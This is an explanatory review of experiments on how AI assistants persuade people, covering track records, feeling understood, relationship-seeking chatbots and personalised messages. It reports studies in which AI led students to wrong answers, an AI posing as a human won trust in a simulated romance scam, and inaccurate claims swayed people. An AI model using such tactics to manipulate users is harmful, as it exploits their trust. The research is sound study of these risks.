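In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded the student 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. A bad record therefore made the assistant less persuasive, but many students still followed its advice after it had misled them every time.

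When another 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers, the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong.

The correct answers matter so much because they are strong evidence that the assistant is an expert. Suppose a student thinks the assistant is equally likely to be an expert, who gets 95% of such questions right, or a guesser, who gets 50%. An expert has about an 81% chance of getting four in a row right (0.95⁴), and a guesser has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). Four correct answers are therefore 13 times as likely from an expert, so the student should be about 93% sure that the assistant is one. But if she never learns which answers were correct, she has only four confident arguments, which a persuasive guesser could also produce.

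Gratitude could explain this pattern too, since people can't be grateful for help they don't know they received. A third experiment, with 420 students, helps separate the explanations. This time the assistant argued against an answer the student had got right and was confident about. Some students talked with it, while others only saw a line stating which answer was correct, with no argument or friendly talk.

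| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The percentages show how often students switched to the assistant's wrong answer. Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, but when students could see the correct answers, a good record made both more persuasive. A one-line hint gives students little to feel fond of or indebted to, so the similar pattern suggests that they were mainly learning whether the source was reliable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because although the effect of a good record on the main measure did not differ detectably between conversations and hints, its effect on a second measure, students' confidence, was somewhat larger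 in conversations.

A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Students trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a helpful record raised trust in the AI more than trust in the humans. If students had been repaying help, we would expect the opposite, since people in the Trust game were much more willing to repay a person than a machine. The students may have thought that a computer that gets four questions right will keep getting them right, while a fellow participant might just have been lucky.

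Students also relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, before it had earned their trust, and their reliance fell mainly when they saw it make mistakes. A company may therefore gain less from giving Ines a wonderful booklet than it would lose from giving her a bad one. She can check the recipes by baking the cake, but she can't check most of the assistant's advice that quickly.

Fogg and Nass's result could have a similar explanation. People who had watched a computer find useful information may have expected it to make good use of their colour comparisons, but they had no such evidence about the identical computer next to it. They would then have worked harder for the first computer because their help seemed less likely to be wasted.

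Ines might renew because she feels indebted to the assistant, or because an assistant that has been useful for a year will probably be useful for another. It would be easier to tell these reasons apart if the assistant asked for something unrelated to how good it is, such as ten minutes of her time to fill in a marketing survey for the company. Nine good recipes are no evidence that the survey is worth her time, so if the booklet made her more likely to fill it in, reliability would be a poor explanation. Jones and colleagues measured only whether people accepted advice, so their experiments can't show whether people would also do that kind of favour for an assistant with a good record.

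## Does feeling understood make people easier to persuade?

Ines could renew because she feels that the assistant understands her, even if she doesn't feel that she owes it anything. For that to happen, AI must be able to make people feel understood, and feeling understood must make people easier to persuade. There is good evidence for the first, but when researchers carefully tested the second with human listeners, they found no effect.

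### From being understood to being close

Relationship researchers use the term *perceived partner responsiveness* for a person's sense that someone understands them, values them and cares about them. Felt recognition is mostly the sense of being understood. Understanding and caring don't always go together. For example, a rival who has studied you for years may understand you very well without caring about you.

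*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) uses the intimacy process model, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988, to explain why responsiveness should bring people closer. In this model, one person reveals something about herself and another responds. If the response makes her feel understood, validated and cared for, she feels closer to him. This depends on how she perceives the response, so it can happen even if he was only being polite.

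Ines's remark about the caraway was a small disclosure of this kind, and the booklet is a very late response to it. The booklet shows that the assistant recorded what she said correctly, which is part of being understood. Whether she also feels valued probably depends on what she thinks the booklet was for.

ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever people typed. Some of them felt that it truly understood them, even though it had no model of its users. People can feel less understood when a chatbot forgets what they have told it. Smith and colleagues describe users of Replika, a companion app, who were frustrated at having to keep reminding their chatbots of their names and interests.

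Smith and colleagues also point out that a chatbot gives its full attention to anyone who downloads it, so its users never feel that it chose them. They cite an experiment in which people spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot's conversations were the most positive in tone, but people found the human partners more responsive and likeable. Jang and colleagues similarly found that people preferred to return a virtual flower to someone who had given one only to them.

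### Ten minutes of good listening

Feeling understood might make people easier to persuade by making them less defensive, leading them to think harder about what they hear and improving their opinion of the speaker. According to BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), scholars and practitioners have promoted high-quality listening for decades as a way to persuade more effectively.

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional canvassers, people who talk to strangers on behalf of campaigns. The canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly chose whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Separately, they randomly chose whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening while participants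 gave their opinions.

This design let the researchers measure the effect of the story with and without good listening. If feeling heard makes people easier to persuade, the story should move them further when the canvasser listens well. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later, but it worked just as well without good listening.

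The canvassers who practised good listening seem to have done it well. Participants thought better of them and thought more about what they heard. So two of the steps that should lead from listening to persuasion did occur, but people were still no easier to persuade.

One possible reason is that being listened to also gives people time to rehearse their own side. If a canvasser asks you to explain your view of immigration and nods for five minutes, you may come away with a clearer idea of why you hold it. You may also take the nodding for agreement. And liking the canvasser more is no reason to change your view.

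The experiment is less informative about Ines for two reasons. First, the canvassers listened to strangers' opinions for ten minutes, and someone can feel heard about immigration without feeling that the listener knows who they are. Second, the experiment measured attitudes, whereas renewing means agreeing to a request. Doing a favour for someone because they were kind to you is quite normal, but it would be odd to change your mind about border policy for that reason.

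### Feeling heard by software

In an experiment from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers also varied the label on the reply, so some participants got an AI's reply labeled as human and others got a person's reply labeled as AI.

People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply than when a person had, and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But they felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. These two effects were similar in size. A later paper, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person when the replies were correctly labeled.

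The drop caused by the label is an example of the *label effect*, the change in how people respond to a message when they are told it came from an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found this effect among 1,050 people, who rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw the human label would give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

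A likely explanation is that people think AI can't feel, care or invest emotionally in a relationship. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe these abilities as what makes support from other people effective. The booklet therefore has to make Ines feel understood even though she knows her assistant is software.

Labeling a reply as AI-written doesn't always cancel the AI's advantage. Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 556 people read about someone's good or bad experience and compared replies to it. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. In the last experiment, 58 people also rated how much each reply conveyed understanding, validation and care. The AI scored higher on this too, which partly explained why its replies seemed more compassionate.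 However, the readers were judging replies to someone else's experience, and it may be easier to rate a machine's comforting generously than to feel comforted by it yourself.

People still tend to choose empathy from other people over empathy from an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a series of upsetting situations, such as arriving to visit your father and learning that he has just died. For each one, participants picked a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI" and read a caring reply, which always came from the source on the label.

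Participants picked the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second, and 62% in a third that also included happy situations. But they rated the AI's replies higher. The difference was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, where student research assistants had written the human replies. It was about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from crisis responders and other people whose replies had been rated highly empathetic.

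Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to read, so they may have picked the AI mainly when they expected it to do well. They were also mostly imagining other people's troubles. Wenger and colleagues therefore added a fourth study, in which 148 people described events from their own lives. They report that, overall, participants again chose humans but rated AI higher.

They also asked how much effort had gone into each reply. On a five-point scale, people in the first two studies rated the AI's replies as 0.6 to 0.8 points more effortful than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people value a present less because software made it easily. They may judge effort by length and detail, without considering how much time it took. Replies that seemed more effortful also made people feel more heard, although this link was stronger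 for human replies. So Ines may feel that a lot of care went into the booklet, even if she knows the assistant made it in ten seconds.

The preference for human empathy may matter less for Ines than these percentages suggest. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose where to look for comfort, while Ines received the booklet without asking a machine to understand her family.

### Arguing less with a machine

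Several experiments have found that telling people they are talking to an AI does not make the AI less persuasive, and some have found that it makes the AI more persuasive. If feeling understood made people much easier to persuade, telling them should have made the AI less persuasive.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's original view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more.

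In pilot studies, people said that an AI is harder to persuade than a person. Many thought that it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing. By not arguing, they missed a chance to remind themselves of the reasons for their own views. Their reluctance to argue has almost nothing to do with feeling understood.

Stanford University (2025) reports a similar result for written messages. Participants read arguments against their own view on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for someone who favoured vaccines. Everyone read the same message, but some believed people had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it were more receptive. In another experiment, they were also more willing to share such arguments and to look for more information about them.

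PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with an AI that argued against it. These conversations, however, reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI.

A label that makes people feel less heard can leave persuasion unchanged or increase it, which counts against the idea that people agree mainly because they feel heard. This evidence isn't decisive, because the label changes several things at once. It might make people agree less because they feel less understood, but also agree more because they don't argue, and the second effect could hide the first. The studies also covered different subjects, from exercise to bereavement, and the label probably affects feeling heard more when the subject is more personal.

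### Expert persuaders against AI

The contest between AI and elite debaters was part of a much larger project that also provides evidence on whether AI persuades through facts or rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and several kinds of human persuader tried to influence 6,923 people.

The first three experiments were about British policy proposals, and a typical text conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so labels couldn't affect the results. They instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

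| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

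People who initially opposed the proposal were also more likely to support it after talking to an AI (48%) than after talking to any of the human groups (24% to 34%).

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance.

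The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers then made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points either way.

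This handicap also changed how people rated the AI and the conversation on scales from 0 to 100. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their rating of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points, and their enjoyment of the conversation fell by 6.4. Their rating of how human-like it seemed rose by 7.5.

The larger drop in the first two ratings suggests that the AI mainly lost its ability to inform. The conversations also support this, since the restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the number of claims, they found no remaining difference in persuasiveness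 between AI and people. This fits with an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, which found that arguments packed with facts worked best, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*.

Some of this information was inaccurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader was getting things wrong. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes may be impressed by how many there are without checking any of them.

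Human persuaders didn't do better with a rapport-based approach either. They reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or reflective listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have relied less on facts because they knew fewer of them or had a more stubborn partner.

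Rapport could still have contributed, because people felt less understood by the slower AI. Removing the handicap made the AI 4.2 points more persuasive and raised ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points. If each extra point of feeling understood made people 0.6 points more likely to agree, that would explain nearly all of the gain in persuasion. Argument strength could explain all of the gain if each extra point in that rating made people 0.36 points more likely to agree. The two ratings changed together, so this comparison can't show which one mattered.

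It isn't clear whether people felt understood before or after they were persuaded, because someone who has just changed her mind may look back and decide that her partner understood her well. A reply of 294 words also has more room than one of 55 to acknowledge what she said, so cutting the facts may have cut the acknowledgements as well. A better test would keep the number of claims the same and vary only how well the AI seemed to understand people. Santoro and colleagues' experiment came close to this with human persuaders, and its result favours information as the explanation for persuasion.

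*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) did vary such qualities separately, but it measured trust instead of persuasion. The researchers instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of each quality and had 115 people use it. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while going from the least to the most warmth raised it by 0.6.

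They also split empathy into two kinds. *Cognitive empathy*, working out what someone is thinking or feeling, raised trust by 0.5 points. *Affective empathy*, sharing the feeling, had no detectable effect on trust, although it made the chatbot seem more human. A booklet that gets Ines's memories right is closer to cognitive empathy, so it might make her trust the assistant a little more. The comparison with competence is somewhat unfair, because a chatbot instructed to be incompetent is bound to lose people's trust. Both kinds of empathy could also affect how much people like an assistant more than how much they believe it.

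### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured compliance by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate some, all or none of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

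The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information again seems to explain its success, but donors' ratings are hard to interpret. Donors rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for making a specific plan to give. They also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that some of these high ratings just reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

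The AI did this without any relationship with the donor or memory of them. The 21 pence result doesn't show how much an assistant that someone had used for a year could get, and the experiment didn't compare the AI with persuaders people already knew. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. If feeling understood affects whether people comply, it might matter most in those relationships.

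In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

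If the effect of one good conversation fades this much, an assistant's influence will depend heavily on how often it talks to someone and when it makes its request. Ines's assistant can talk to her every day, and it asked for the renewal only a week after the booklet. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### A week with an attentive stranger

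*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines longer contact, which is closer to Ines's situation. The researchers simulated the stage of a romance scam in which a criminal builds trust with someone online before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a person and the other was an AI, and both followed similar instructions.

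At the end of the week, people trusted the AI more than the person. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, and less certain for how reliable each partner seemed. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the person.

This looks much more like people complying because they felt understood than anything in the canvassing experiment does. One participant said that the AI partner was a very good listener and "made me feel heard and understood". People still trusted the AI when it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, and they readily accepted an excuse such as being forgetful that day.

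But feeling understood wasn't the only difference between the partners. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages, so they also spent far more time talking to it that week. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred one app to the other. With 22 participants, luck could also explain part of the six-person gap. Because participants thought the AI was human, the result may not apply to Ines, who knows she is talking to an AI.

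### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew they were talking to an AI. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or showing interest in the user as a friend would.

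To do this, they added a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. A setting of +1 made the chatbot as warm and sociable as possible, −1 made it cold and formal, and zero left its behavior unchanged.

People who got the relationship-seeking versions scored 10.3 points higher on perceived understanding, which covered feeling understood, feeling connected and feeling that the AI was aware of their thoughts. They also scored 6.0 points higher on sadness when conversations ended. These effects peaked when the relationship-seeking dial was at about half strength and declined beyond that. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version with the dial at 0.28.

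The researchers' closest measure to compliance was reliance. They asked people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it gave them. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by only 2.7 points, although it raised perceived understanding almost four times as much. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or political ones. Emotional topics raised perceived understanding by just 3.5 points, but reliance by 8.6.

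The change that made people feel most understood was not the one that most increased their reliance on the AI, which suggests that feeling understood was not the main reason they relied on it. Part of the explanation may be that a conversation about a quarrel with your sister produces more advice you can act on than one about tax policy. People also rated the relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, so they seem to have judged the chatbot's usefulness separately from how much they enjoyed its company.

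Perceived understanding also fell, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same four weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Those who had used a relationship-seeking version also became more interested in AI companionship. So someone might keep a subscription because she would miss the assistant, even if she felt less understood than at the start.

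Half of the participants had a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose chatbot could not. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and little difference to most other outcomes. It moved them about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, while relationship-seeking moved them about 14.

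People rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when the versions had no memory. Users can apparently mistake a warm manner for knowledge about them. The trial used a far smaller model than today's leading ones, and its memory only gave the model old chats to draw on. Nobody received anything like nine recipes from their grandmother's kitchen, so a single striking use of memory might still have an effect that a month of ordinary recall did not.

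## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

Suppose the company drops the booklet and sends Ines only the quiet reminder about the year of conversations she would lose. Because the reminder looks to her like the message everyone gets, she can't feel recognised by it or indebted for it. If it works better than the standard reminder, that is probably because its argument suits her.

Covert tailoring of this kind can help only if people differ in what persuades them. Imagine a company with two reminders, one about losing memories and one about price. The memory reminder moves half of its customers 10 points towards renewing, and the price reminder moves them 8. For the other half it is the reverse. If everyone gets the same reminder, the average shift is 9 points. If the company always picks the right one, the average is 10, so knowing its customers perfectly gains it one point.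 If it picks correctly only 60% of the time, the average is 9.2. In general,

gain = d × (q − ½),

where d is how much better the right message works than the wrong one (2 points here) and q is the share of customers who get the right one.

A small gain can therefore mean that people don't differ much (d is small), or that the company can't tell them apart (q is close to ½). Researchers keep finding small gains from personalised persuasion, and their disagreements are mostly about which of these explanations is right.

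### Extraverts' iPhones

The early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and a related model write adverts and political appeals for people with particular personalities or values. One prompt asked for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 people compared the two. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the advert written for an extravert. The pattern was similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

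Later studies also asked people how much they would pay. Among 192 people who read several iPhone adverts one at a time, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. When 320 people each saw only one version of an advert, they still rated it better if it matched their personality, but any effect on what they would pay was too small to detect.

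Matz and colleagues conclude that personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones. However, most of their studies compared adverts written for people like the reader with adverts written for a different kind of person. An introvert may dislike being told that a phone is perfect for the life of the party. The advert written for introverts would then do better, even if it worked no better than a plain one. Only the last study, with 297 people, compared personalised adverts with plain ones.

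Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared targeted messages with untargeted ones in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave GPT-4 people's details during the experiment so that it could write each person a message about a political issue. The messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were not detectably more persuasive than the untargeted ones.

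The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Matz and colleagues mostly used personality and asked people to rate messages, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic details and measured persuasion on political issues. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the null result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they point out that they had tested one model with one style of prompt, and had said that their findings might be a lower bound on what such models can do. Eder and colleagues describe a study by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky with a result in between, in which AI-written political adverts did slightly better when they matched people's personalities.

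An experiment on immigration and school policy comes closest to Ines's reminder. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 people's backgrounds and views, and had it write each person a tailored message but told it not to mention those characteristics explicitly. Other people got a message GPT-4 wrote without any information about them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as only a modest gain over a well-crafted generic message.

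### What an 81% increase in odds means

The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

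| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

All three rows use a human opponent without personal data as the baseline.

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50 out of 100 people would end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds are 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, or about 64 people out of 100. That is 14 more people, though "81%" may sound like far more. If only 20 out of 100 would have agreed with the human, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.453, or about 31 people out of 100. Salvi and colleagues also express their result by saying that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive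 than a human 64.4% of the time.

Other researchers have misdescribed this figure. Eder and colleagues report it as a higher "chance" of increasing someone's agreement. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites it as evidence that personalisation has a decisive role, and describes the comparison as being with a persuader that lacked personal data. But that persuader was human, so the 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data.

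The first two rows of the table show the effect of the data alone. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49%. The original paper reported this increase as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. If GPT-4 without the data would have won over 50 people out of 100, the interval puts the number with the data between 49 and 69.

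If the personal data did help, it isn't clear how. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the data, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that it picked different points to argue. It was allowed only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which probably made its choice of argument matter more.

### Less than half a point

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personalisation far more precisely. This is the study of almost 77,000 people mentioned earlier, which found that factual arguments work best. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI, for nine minutes on average, and rated their views on a 0 to 100 scale before and after. Some of the AIs, chosen at random, had information about the person they were talking to.

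The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- **Prompting.** The AI's instructions included the person's starting position on the issue, from 0 to 100, and a short explanation of it in the person's own words.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on thousands of earlier conversations that had been especially persuasive. About half of these came with personal data, so a model could learn how successful persuaders had used it.
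- **Choosing between replies.** At each turn, an AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a separate model picked the one it predicted would persuade this person most. For half of the conversations, that model could use personal data.

The data used for fine-tuning and for choosing replies also included each person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their opinion, as well as how important the issue was to them.

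Personalisation added 0.43 points across all methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point in any of the three experiments. By comparison, telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised its total effect by 2.29 points, from about 8.3 to 10.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Personalisation therefore added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. Telling the AI to appeal to the person's core moral values, which is also a kind of tailoring, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

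The effect is small, but it is unlikely to be zero. In the reminder formula, a gain of 0.43 points could mean that the AI matched everyone with the right message, and that the right message was only 0.86 points better than the wrong one. In that case, more data about people would not help. It could also mean that the AI matched only 60% of people correctly, and that the right message was 4.3 points better. Perfect knowledge would then raise the gain to 2.15 points, nearly as much as the gain from instructing the AI to use facts. Real conversations don't fall into just two types, as the formula assumes, but a formula with twenty types would have the same ambiguity.

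The AI was given each person's age, gender, education and party, along with their opinion on the issue and their reasons for it, in their own words. It had no life history, past conversations or purchases, and many thousands of people would give the same answers to the demographic questions. But for a nine-minute argument about rail fares, a person's opinion and reasons may be more useful than a year of conversations about cooking.

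The AIs without personal data could also learn what people cared about from their replies. An AI that makes many claims can include some that suit a worried parent and some that suit a taxpayer, without knowing which of them it is talking to. Both abilities could reduce the advantage of knowing someone beforehand.

Research on adverts suggests something similar, though less directly. In one experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 400 people chose between AI-written and human-written adverts tailored to particular personality traits. They chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. In another, 800 people compared adverts built on general principles, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared tailored adverts with untailored ones, and the second also used images, so they show only that AI's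 advantage over human writers doesn't depend on personalisation.

### When the AI has the wrong person

A message tailored to the wrong kind of person could do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this with donations. The study sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person read six social media posts from real cancer charities, written by an AI or a human. Two posts were generic, two addressed the person's own group, and two addressed someone very different. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might read an appeal meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

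In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised less. The evidence that wrong personalisation reduced donations is fairly weak. Each person was dividing a fixed sum, so giving more to one charity meant giving less to the others. When the researchers reanalysed the results to allow for this, the overall effect of personalisation was only borderline.

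The second experiment, with 642 people, had a different pattern. Correctly personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. The gain from correct personalisation was about a quarter of a cent per post.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. In the first, trained behavioural scientists had written for groups they might not belong to. But the AI's posts were the same in both experiments, and the effect of personalisation on donations did not differ detectably between human and AI posts. Chance may explain part of the improvement.

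People's ratings were more consistent than their donations. In both experiments, they rated the AI's wrongly personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly personalised posts as no more persuasive. In the second experiment, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.55 for wrongly personalised posts, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for correctly personalised posts. The ratings alone suggest that a charity shouldn't personalise its posts, but the same people's donations suggest that it should.

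The wrong profiles were also wrong about nearly everything. A real user model is more likely to get most things right and one thing wrong, for example by taking a gift purchase as a sign of the buyer's own hobby. If the tailoring is covert, the reader may just find the resulting message a little irrelevant. A generic message is still the safer choice when the data are poor, and it is what Caffier and colleagues recommend.

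### Would a year of conversations be different?

Someone who thinks tailoring adds little can point to the 0.43 points, Hackenburg and Margetts's null result and the corrected result from Salvi and colleagues. Older evidence also suggests that people respond in much the same way. In 59 randomised experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, cited by Salvi and colleagues, political adverts had small effects whoever saw them. If the same facts persuade nearly everybody, d is small and even a perfect user model would hardly help.

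The *thin-data objection* is that these experiments tested the wrong kind of knowledge. An AI that knows Ines is a 41-year-old graduate who votes for the centre-left still has little idea which argument would move her. It would have an obvious one to try if it knew she has regretted for years that nobody wrote down her grandmother's recipes. Salvi and colleagues expected larger effects from personality and moral values than from the six facts they used.

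*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 people and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Only one comparison, from Salvi and colleagues' debates, used personalisation, so we can learn almost nothing from the average about whether personal data make an AI more persuasive.

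*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used much richer data. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships with others. One group's chatbot had a summary of their earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot had a profile based on a survey that typically took 26 minutes and covered their personality, hobbies, life events and circumstances. The remaining group's chatbot had no information about them.

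People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. They felt no closer to the personalised chatbots and found them no more useful or competent. At the end, everyone did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, about half a suggestion on average, but the researchers looked at many outcomes, and a difference this size could have been due to chance.

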